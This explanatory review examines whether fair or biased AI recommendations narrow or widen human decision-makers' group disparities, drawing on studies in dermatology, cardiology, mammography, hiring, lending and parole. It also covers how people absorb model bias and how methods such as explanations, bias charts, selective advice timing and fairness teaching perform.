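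Greater accuracy alone would not have this effect in the example above. If the doctor adopts 60% of correct suggestions for light skin and 40% for dark skin, a model that is right 84% of the time widens the gap to almost 17 points, because the doctor has more correct suggestions to adopt unevenly. Something else must have changed too. Physicians who saw that the stronger model was usually right may have trusted it more evenly across skin tones. On images where both versions made the same suggestion, primary-care physicians changed their answers 61% of the time with the stronger version and 54% with the weaker one. The stronger version may also have helped with different patients, because the original network tended to be right about textbook cases, while the random corrections gave the stronger version right answers on unusual ones too. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

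In their own experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary-care physicians advice that was right about 79% of the time. They also gave 623 members of the public advice that was right 83% of the time and asked them to tell a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The table shows the results, with gaps in favour of light skin given in percentage points. The last column gives the gap the averaging formula predicts if the advice was equally accurate for both skin tones.

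| Participants | Accuracy without and with advice | Gap without advice | Gap with advice | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-care physicians | 11.5% and 33.0% | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Members of the public | 69.7% and 75.8% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The predictions use adoption rates inferred from the gains in accuracy, about 0.32 for the physicians and 0.45 for the public. The close match suggests that both groups used the advice fairly evenly, but the measurements are too imprecise to establish this. The physicians' gap fell by 1.7 points, less than the standard error of the gap that remained, and their unaided gap was not statistically significant either. The models' own accuracy also differed between skin tones, by 5.6 points in the physicians' task and 2.1 points in the public's.

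The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Other evidence is scarce. For *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) searched two medical databases in June 2026 and found 16 studies comparing physicians' or students' accuracy by skin tone. Eleven found lower accuracy on darker skin, three found higher accuracy and two found no significant difference. Only the experiment by Groh and colleagues tested AI support. All 16 studies came from North America or Europe, so they provide little evidence about doctors who mostly treat patients with dark skin.

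Models may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a review of 18 studies, found that diagnostic models still tended to be more accurate on lighter skin.

### A condition that stops the gap from growing

Donahue and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, combining a person's judgement with a model's cannot produce a gap in errors larger than both of their separate gaps. They divide patients into kinds, and the doctor and the model each have their own error rate for each kind. They assume that the doctor's error rate with advice lies between these two rates for every kind.

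Let kind 1 be the patients with the highest error rate when the doctor has advice, and kind 2 those with the lowest. Write h for the doctor's error rate alone, m for the model's and c for the doctor's with advice. The condition is that the doctor does at least as well as the model on one of these two kinds, and the model does at least as well as the doctor on the other. If the model is better on kind 1 and the doctor on kind 2, then c₁ ≤ h₁ and c₂ ≥ h₂, so

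c₁ − c₂ ≤ h₁ − h₂.

The gap with advice is then no larger than the doctor's own. If the doctor is better on kind 1 and the model on kind 2, then by the same argument the gap with advice is no larger than the model's. So if the model is equally accurate for everyone, the doctor's gap cannot grow, even if the doctor follows the advice selectively.

The condition fails when the model is more accurate than the doctor for both groups, so the guarantee does not cover the cases where a model could help most. In the photograph experiment, primary-care physicians were right on 13% of the main images, while the weaker model was right on more than half of them for each skin tone. The model's task was easier because it had only nine answers to choose from. A doctor who is less accurate than the model for both groups can widen the gap by accepting its help for one group and refusing it for the other.

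It is also easier to apply to narrow kinds of case than to whole skin-tone groups. In the opening example, a doctor who adopts the model's advice evenly is right about 58 patients with light skin, more than the doctor or the model alone, because the two are right about different patients. This violates the assumption that the combined error rate lies between the doctor's and the model's, unless the group is divided further.

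Donahue and colleagues also show that if a doctor with advice is more accurate on average than either the doctor or the model alone, at least one kind of patient gains nothing from the advice. For every kind to gain, the model would have to be more accurate than the doctor on all of them, and then adding the doctor's judgement could only make the model's results worse.

In one of their invented examples, a doctor grades the severity of a disease for two equally common kinds of patient. The doctor's average error is 1.15 grades for the first kind and 0.35 for the second, while the model's is 0.20 and 0.80. If the doctor relies mostly on the model for the first kind and mostly on their own judgment for the second, the errors become 0.44 and 0.46. The overall average falls to 0.45, below the model's 0.50 and the doctor's 0.75. The gap between the two kinds almost disappears, but partly because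 the error for the second kind is higher than with the doctor alone.

### Advice from a language model about chest pain

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 50 US physicians advised by the language model GPT-4. Each physician watched an actor playing a patient describe the same chest pain. The patient was a white man for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half. The physicians answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after consulting GPT-4. Each group gave 100 answers.

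| Patient | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The initial disparity favoured the Black woman, so the trial cannot show whether advice corrects a bias against Black women. An earlier study using the same case had found bias in physicians' decisions, and Goh and colleagues had expected to test for it again. They suggest physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them by video call.

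The researchers conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. Their results are consistent with that, but the advice barely reduced the existing gap, from 16 points to 15. Although accuracy rose by nearly equal numbers of percentage points, the physicians corrected about a third of their mistakes for the white man and nearly half for the Black woman. If they had corrected 40% for each patient, the gap would have fallen to about 10 points. With only 25 physicians per patient, the difference in the share of mistakes corrected could easily be chance.

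Everyone received advice, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions. The trial also used only one case, and the two patients differed in both race and gender, so it cannot separate the effects of race and gender.

### Breast cancer screening in US clinics

The largest recent study comes from routine care. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, compared 370,692 mammograms taken before 109 US sites adopted an AI system with 208,891 taken afterwards. The system marked suspicious areas and rated each scan. If a radiologist did not recall a woman for more tests but the AI's rating was above a threshold, a specialist also reviewed the scan. The original radiologist made the final decision.

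The table gives results per 1,000 scans. Its first column of figures follows from the published increases.

| Women | Cancers found before | Extra cancers found | Relative increase | Extra recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, non-Hispanic | 4.5 | 0.91 | 20.4% | 5.9 |
| Hispanic | 3.3 | 0.73 | 21.8% | 9.9 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 5.6 | 1.23 | 21.8% | 4.8 |

Louis and colleagues describe these benefits as equitable because detection rose by about a fifth in every group. They attribute the smaller absolute gains for Black and Hispanic women to a lower incidence of breast cancer. But the detection rate depends on both how many women have cancer and how many cancers radiologists miss, so it cannot show whether a gap in accuracy closed. If radiologists originally found 80% of cancers in white women and 70% in Black women, a 20% relative increase for both would raise these rates to 96% and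 84%, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 12.

The extra recalls look less evenly spread than the benefits. For each extra cancer found, the clinics recalled about 14 more Hispanic women, compared with about 6 more Black women and 4 more white women. The adjusted analysis found no significant difference in the system's effects by race or ethnicity, so these figures may partly reflect chance. The study also compared two periods instead of randomising, and a specialist's second look could account for some of the improvement. Seven of the study's nine authors worked for DeepHealth, the company behind the system.

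Two other recent studies do not measure how advice changes the gap in a doctor's accuracy between patient groups. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) used 306,839 past UK mammograms to simulate replacing one of two human readers with an AI. In every ethnic group, the results were no worse than with two human readers by more than a set margin, but no radiologist saw the AI's advice. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) tested a model used to speed up follow-up for high-risk women at a clinic serving disadvantaged patients, but it included too few other patients for comparison to show whether disparities fell.

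*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on text-only cases. A roughly fair recommender may therefore already exist for some diagnostic tasks, but the study tested GPT-5 without physicians.

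## What happens when the recommender is itself biased?

Under the averaging formula, a biased model can still narrow a person's gap. If a recruiter favours women by 20 points and adopts half of the advice of a model that favours them by 10, the gap falls to 15. But a colleague with no gap who also adopted half of the advice would end up with a gap of 5. The model widens the gap when its own is larger than the person's. Peng and colleagues' bag-of-words model seems to have done this for surgeons, and the Joint Research Centre's generic AI shifted choices towards men.

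### Following biased advice in both directions

Wilson and colleagues tested racially biased advice on 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four had similar qualifications, and their names and memberships in student and ethnic associations indicated their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining tasks, participants chose two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often the two were White.

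The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Neutral advice recommended one White candidate and one from the other group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group. To set the level of moderate bias, they had three language models rank similar résumés. The models favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time, for both low-status jobs such as housekeeper and high-status jobs such as construction manager. The moderately biased advice either matched those rates or reversed them.

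Each participant did one task without advice, then one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. The analysis covers 1,526 tasks. The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and the estimated probability that participants did so.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
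|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75.0% | 77% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25.0% | 24% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

For high-status jobs, severely biased advice moved participants' choices by about 40 percentage points towards whichever group it favoured. The averaging formula implies an adoption rate of 0.81 in both directions, about twice the average weight of advice that Bailey and colleagues found. For low-status jobs, the implied rates are 0.74 for advice that favoured White candidates and 0.67 for advice against them. Participants mostly followed the advice, with little sign that they did so selectively based on which group it favoured.

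The task probably made the advice unusually persuasive. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants didn't have to choose a weaker candidate to follow the advice, and they may have welcomed a way to break the tie. The advice also never included the unqualified candidate, so it looked competent. Since each participant saw severely biased advice only once, they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who sees a model repeatedly pass over stronger candidates might resist its advice more.

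### Why the neutral advice does not test correction

Wilson and colleagues conclude that people choose White and other candidates equally often when they have no advice or unbiased advice. For high-status jobs, there was no disparity without advice, so the similar result with unbiased advice doesn't show whether such advice can correct one.

For low-status jobs, participants slightly favored non-White candidates without advice and White candidates with neutral advice. This 12-point change could easily be due to chance. Participants always did the task without advice first, so practice could also explain part of any difference.

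Even if participants had been biased, this measure could have missed a correction. Someone who follows neutral advice chooses one White candidate and one from the other group, then fills a third place, which decides which group gets two. A participant who strongly prefers White candidates could therefore follow every neutral recommendation and still choose two of them every time. A better test would use participants with a known preference and have them choose two of four candidates, so that anyone who followed neutral advice would choose one from each group.

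### People who doubted the advice

Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor after the tasks had often followed them. When severely biased advice opposed White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

Among participants who said the advice had not been important to them, choices changed by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar stereotypes are easier to recognise and therefore to resist. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small. Participants also gave a single rating to all the advice, so a low rating may reflect a different task from the one in which they followed it.

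Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test uses how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure their associations, in this case between race and social status. Many employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher, and for low-status jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was lower by a similar amount.

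This is weak evidence that the test protects people from biased advice. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high- and low-status jobs, but no comparison between two specific conditions was significant. The shift appeared in participants' choices overall and did not detectably depend on what the advice recommended. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices, so if taking the test had an effect, it may simply have reminded them about stereotypes.

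### Does absorbed bias outlast the model?

An employer that discovers a biased model can switch it off, but recruiters may already have learned from it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a medical task. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. Some also saw a label that supposedly came from an AI. The labels were right for every kind of sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, for which they were always wrong. A biased model may similarly fail one group of people consistently.

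The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. They hardly ever misclassified the others.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment, AI then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |

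People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. In the second experiment, their error rate fell by about half but remained well above that of people who had never had the AI. In the third, it hardly fell at all. They also tended to make the same mistake on a new kind of sample, with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

Practice did not protect people either. The last group in the table did the task well without help, but made as many mistakes as the others once the AI's labels appeared. Noticing the AI's mistakes was evidently not enough to protect people, since 81% of those in the third experiment did notice them.

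Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the phase without the AI was part of the same short experiment. The participants also judged coloured cells, about which they presumably had no strong opinions. There is some evidence of a similar effect in the workplace. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and started to use them.

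Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to a model and then to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

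Another 50 people then worked with the network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 50% of the time. In the last block of trials with it, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they must have learned its bias rather than copied it case by case. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's did not become more likely to answer "more sad".

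Part of the difference came from what participants believed about their partner. When the researchers described the network as another person, participants still picked up its bias, but less of it.

Accurate advice can also improve people's own judgments. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, and worked with three algorithms in turn. The average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5 when they worked with an algorithm that was always accurate. When they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures the two influenced them equally.

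The result with the accurate algorithm is encouraging for fair recommenders, but it has the same limitation as the neutral-advice result in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Before using the algorithm, participants had no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate, so there was no shared bias to correct. They became more accurate, but this result does not show that accurate advice makes biased people less biased.

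Glickman and Sharot also tested a bias about race and gender. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, to create pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Before seeing these pictures, 100 participants looked at six faces at a time and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time, and this rose to 38% after they saw the pictures. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. Briefly seeing biased output, without receiving any recommendation, was enough to change participants' choices, at least for a while.

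### How a fair model becomes biased

A recommender that is fair when an employer first uses it may not stay fair. One reason is that companies retrain models on recent decisions, including biased ones made by the people using them.

Suppose again that a recruiter favours women by 20 points and adopts half of a fair model's advice. The gap in their decisions falls to 10 points. If the employer then trains a new model on those decisions and the model reproduces the gap, its advice will favour women by 10 points, and the recruiter's gap will rise to 15. After another round of training, it will be 17.5. In general, the gap after n rounds is

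H(1 − aⁿ),

where H is the recruiter's gap without advice and a is the adoption rate. The gap climbs back towards 20, and the benefit of the fair model disappears. A higher adoption rate only slows this down. At a = 0.9, the gap starts at 2 points but reaches 13 after ten rounds.

The outcome is worse if each new model exaggerates the gap in its training data. If the recruiter adopts half of the advice and each model multiplies that gap by 1.5, the gap in decisions approaches 40 points, twice what the recruiter would have produced alone.

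Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated the bias in its data by much more than that, which they traced to inconsistency in the answers. If 53% of the answers in the training data are "sad" and nothing about the faces predicts which ones, a model that always answers "sad" will be right 53% of the time, while one that answers "sad" for a random 53% of cases will be right only about 50% of the time. A model trained to be as accurate as possible will therefore always answer "sad". The network did classify every set of faces as sad when it was trained on random answers with this slight tilt, but its bias was only 3 points when it was trained on correct answers altered to have the same tilt. Recruiters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices, so records of their decisions may be a particularly risky source of training data.

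Some deployed tools learn from past choices less directly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants using online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the job played from how random people in its database played. If an employer had mostly hired from one group, the model could learn to favor applicants who played like that group, even though race was not an input. The company tried to remove such bias from each model before using it.

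A model can also become biased while it is in use, even if its training data were fair. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models act as hiring consultants in an imaginary city. For each of 40 job openings, a model chose one of four applicants, each from a different invented group, and then learned whether the choice had succeeded. Applicants from every group were equally likely to succeed, but the models began to steer each group into particular kinds of job, more than people had in the same game.

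The models became biased because they explored too little. Suppose every applicant has a 90% chance of success and a model chooses a Tufa for the first medical job. That choice will probably succeed, which makes the model more likely to choose another Tufa next time. It then gets no evidence that an Aima would have been just as likely to succeed. Real employers face the same problem, known as selective labels, because they don't see how the people they reject would have performed.

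Real applications contain more than a group label, though, which may help. In a similar task about where to resettle refugees, most models relied less on ethnic group when they also knew each person's age and education. Asking models to be fair in the hiring game had a limited effect. It worked much better to give them a bonus that shrank each time they chose another person from the same group for the same kind of job. With that incentive, almost all the models spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random choice would. Wu and colleagues caution that such a bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups actually differ in, for example, education.

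In their results, newer and more capable models sorted the groups more strongly than older ones did, although newer models tend to do better on standard bias tests, which present one case at a time. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most extreme. More capable models have since replaced o3 and the others, and the trend may not have continued. Still, an employer that found its old model fair cannot assume the same of a new one, and the standard tests may miss this kind of bias.

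The models in Wu and colleagues' game made decisions without a person involved. A recruiter who followed most of such a model's advice would give it more of the same one-sided evidence. A recruiter who often overruled it might give other groups a chance, unless the recruiter's preferences matched the model's.

### Disparities that a pooled audit can hide

Even a regular audit can miss a biased model if it combines data that should be kept separate. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

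| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule for Black applicants and the warehouse job fails it for White applicants, but an auditor who saw only the last row would find perfect equality.

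Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

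US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis position by position. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if it failed the rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at those positions as often as the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

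Opposite biases that cancel out, as in the warehouse example, probably explain little of the difference between the two analyses, because only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. More likely, the average hid the worst positions because it included many others where the gap was small. Combining positions by type of occupation also hid most of the problem.

The number of affected applicants could be higher, because most applicants did not report their race and the researchers left out positions with too few who did. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so adverse impact does not prove that a model misjudged anyone or that an employer broke the law. The data come from one company that used games to assess applicants, and tools that read résumés may behave differently.

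New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but official guidance does not always call for an audit of each position. The city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers. A vendor could pass such an audit with a biased recommender and sell it as fair, and an employer could then give it to managers in good faith.

When many employers use one company's models, applicants may also face the same bias repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended by the models for any of them, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Different recruiters may have different biases, so an applicant rejected by one can still succeed with another.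 That is less likely when both use the same company's models.

Bommasani and colleagues could not see what managers did with the recommendations. They cite Bursell and Roumbanis's study of a large company as evidence that people's decisions can be more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them. Managers at the employers Bommasani and colleagues studied may have had little chance to correct the models' bias. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers assume that applicants without a recommendation were very likely to be rejected. If that is right, the recommendations worked like a biased shortlist, and even a manager with no bias would have reproduced the disparity.

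## Can the correction be made stronger, and does it last?

A recruiter who favours women by 20 points and adopts half of a fair model's advice still favours them by 10. Under the averaging formula, (1 − a)H + aM, an employer who keeps the model fair can shrink that gap by raising the adoption rate, a, or by reducing the recruiter's own gap, H. Explanations and warnings change how the advice is presented, and selective timing changes when the recruiter sees it, so these methods mainly affect a. Teaching aims to reduce H, so its effect could in principle last after the advice stops.

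Raising adoption is risky because people may also follow bad advice more readily. If the recruiter's adoption rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a fair model leaves a gap of 4 points instead of 10. But if a later version of the model favours men by 30 points, the recruiter's decisions will favour men by 20 points instead of 5.

### Explaining the advice

Highlighting gendered words nearly halved one gender gap in an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which 600 participants each read 14 biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers but only 22% of the male professors, a gap of 19 points. With highlighting, the gap was 10 points.

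Suspicion that the model was unfair seems to explain the change. Participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that the override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher when participants saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related words highlighted.

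Overriding right advice along with wrong advice did little harm to accuracy because of how the researchers chose the biographies. Of the six women whom the model labelled as teachers, three were teachers and three were professors, so overriding one label at random was as likely to fix a mistake as to cause one. If the model had been right about nine in ten of these labels, ten random overrides would on average have fixed one mistake and caused nine.

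Highlighting also shows which words a model uses, but not whether its recommendations are fair. A group-aware model of the kind Gillis and colleagues studied would use gender explicitly, so people might reject advice that could have corrected their beliefs. They might not suspect a biased model that relied on less obvious features.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested biased models of both kinds. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of every five men but only two of every five women. For some participants it used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had contributed to the prediction.

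The charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. Compared with people who saw no charts, those who did judged fewer women likely to repay in both cases. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped participants rationalise the model's predictions. These results seem to conflict with Schoeffer and colleagues' finding that gendered explanations led to more overrides. The difference may be because the loan charts showed gender beside plausible factors such as employment, which gave participants other reasons to agree with the model.

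Participants then learned that the model was biased, and some also learned which universities were associated with women. For the model that used universities, these warnings made the decisions of people who had the charts more equal and lowered accuracy by about 1%. But people with both charts and warnings were not significantly fairer than people with neither, so the warnings may only have undone the harm from the charts. Some participants trusted the model even after the warning, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

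If charts make people agree more with a biased model, they might also strengthen the correction from a fair one. Neither experiment tested a fair model or included unaided decisions. The wider evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to increase adoption only when the advice is good. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of research on AI-advised decisions, reports that many studies found explanations made people's reliance on advice less appropriate.

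### Showing people a chart of the model's bias

Daish and colleagues put the warning on the decision screen. Their 48 participants made parole decisions without help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's supposed ethnic bias and how much each feature contributed to it. A random number generator produced the figures, and half of the charts showed high bias.

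The balanced advice recommended denying parole to half of the reoffenders and half of the non-reoffenders in every group. It was therefore fair on every measure but no more informative than a coin flip.

The table shows the average gap in how often participants denied parole, in percentage points and ignoring its direction. The last column gives the average gap expected if a participant flipped a coin for every case.

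| Condition | Decisions per participant | Black and white candidates | Women and men | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| Advice | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Advice and chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer. However, to keep opposite biases from cancelling out, they ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so chance differences also count as bias. Chance matters more when there are fewer decisions. One extra denial creates a gap of 25 points with four Black and four white candidates, but only about 6 points with 16 of each.

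The racial gap fell by almost exactly as much as it would have if everyone had decided by flipping a coin. The gap between women and men also fell, although the charts were only about ethnicity. Daish and colleagues had found in an earlier simulation that differences in the number of decisions had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the coin-flip figures.

Among candidates who did not reoffend, the racial gap in denials fell from 40 points to 20 with plain advice. Coin flips would have reduced it from 38 to 27, so this result is harder to attribute to chance than the others. Fair advice may therefore have helped a little, but the study does not show that the charts did. The comparison would have been much more informative if participants had made the same number of decisions in every condition.

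The charts did not raise adoption either. Participants agreed with 59% of the plain recommendations and 57% of those with a chart. Because half of the decisions would match by chance, these figures imply adoption rates of about 0.18 and 0.13. The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. Participants correctly identified the direction of the AI's supposed bias only 60% of the time.

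### Choosing when to advise

Another approach is to give advice only when the person seems likely to need it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this by having participants estimate whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Each participant first made an estimate alone. One model then compared that estimate with another model's risk score to determine whether to show the score. Participants who saw the score could change their answer.

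Noti and Chen trained the second model on 6,250 unaided estimates from Green and Chen's earlier experiment. They labelled each estimate "advise" if the risk score had been more accurate than the person, which was true for a third of them, and "do not advise" otherwise. They enlarged the data with slightly altered copies of the cases and simulated estimates. The model, a random forest, predicts the label from the risk score, the person's estimate and the defendant's details, excluding race.

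In the main experiment, 1,096 online participants each assessed 50 defendants. The table compares five ways of timing the advice. Accuracy is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. Influence is the weight of advice in cases where participants saw the score.

| When participants saw the score | Accuracy | Influence | Racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 0.094 |
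| At random | 0.755 | 0.77 | 0.102 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 | 0.152 |
| When the second model chose | 0.781 | 0.81 | 0.145 |
| Whenever it beat their estimate | 0.825 | 0.79 | 0.138 |

The last row uses the known outcomes, so it shows what perfect timing could achieve. The disparity measure combines two kinds of error:

disparity = P(kept terms) × (FPR_Black − FPR_white) + P(broke terms) × (FNR_white − FNR_Black).

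Here FPR is the rate at which participants gave high-risk ratings to defendants who kept to their terms, and FNR is the rate at which they gave low-risk ratings to defendants who broke them. A positive disparity means participants rated Black defendants more harshly.

Selective timing of the advice improved accuracy, but racial disparity was lowest when participants had no advice. The risk score was group-blind, but its disparity was higher than that of any group of participants, so it made their decisions less equal. Selective timing hardly reduced this effect.

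Participants gave much more weight to advice when they saw it less often. With the second model's timing, they saw the score in 37% of cases and moved 81% of the way towards it in those cases, an average weight of about 0.30 over all cases. Participants who always saw the score gave it almost the same weight, 0.32, so its disparity could affect decisions about as much in both groups.

The overall disparity does not show how each type of error changed. Compared with constant advice, selective timing reduced the share of low-risk defendants wrongly rated high risk from 46% to 32% for Black defendants and from 30% to 13% for white defendants. The gap between the groups grew from 16 to 19 percentage points, but this change was not statistically significant. The gap in the share of high-risk defendants wrongly rated low risk fell from 13 points to 5. Participants who always saw the score also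 gave it more weight when it raised the estimated risk of a Black defendant than when it raised that of a white defendant. With selective timing, this difference disappeared, but the disparity in the score itself remained.

Selective timing might work better with a fair model, because it could offer advice when a person's bias had led to a mistake. But Noti and Chen trained their second model only to improve accuracy. A designer who also wanted to narrow the gap would have to train for that, much as Madras and colleagues did when deciding which cases to pass to a person. An employer would also need past unaided decisions with known outcomes, which are scarce in hiring. Since people follow occasional advice more closely, a mistake in it could do more damage.

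### Teaching people to make fairer decisions

In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's own judgement so that they would not need advice on each case. Participants judged whether possible tenants had high incomes or whether loan applicants were a high credit risk. The system fitted a logistic regression, called the student model, to each participant's answers to estimate which facts they relied on. It then fitted a second version, called the teacher model, to the same answers with a penalty for selecting one group more often than the other.

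The system used both models to choose examples for the participant. Write w for the student model's weights and w* for the teacher's. If the student model learned from an example with features x and answer y, its weights would become

w′ = w − η∇L(x, y),

where L measures its error on that example and η controls how far it adjusts. The system picked the examples that would bring w′ closest to w*. It told participants how they should have judged these people, and showed the criteria they seemed to use beside the fairer ones.

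The fairer criteria were not necessarily more accurate. The system derived them from the participant's own answers, not from actual incomes or repayments, so it could remove a group gap and still lead the participant to rely on the wrong facts. Several participants doubted the criteria for similar reasons. One questioned why people from Taiwan should have higher incomes than people from the United States.

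Yang and colleagues tested 459 people and continued with 99 who favoured white people or men. They gave 49 of them the personal guidance and told the other 50 only how often they had selected people from each group, as two percentages. After five rounds, everyone judged another 100 profiles. Many people had become fairer, with no significant difference between those who received the guidance and those who saw only the percentages.

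It is also unclear how much either method helped, because every participant received some feedback. The researchers had selected people with an initial gap of at least three points. About 37% of the profiles in the income task were of white people, so in a test of 100 profiles, one different answer about a white person would change the gap by almost three points. Some participants would probably have had a smaller gap the second time even without any teaching.

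The guidance did change how people thought about their decisions. Participants who received it were more likely to say they had reconsidered what fairness meant, were less confident that they had been fair, and changed more of the criteria they used. Nineteen of them identified a specific bias in their own criteria, compared with three of the people who saw only the percentages. People in that second group mostly adjusted their choices until the numbers looked more equal.

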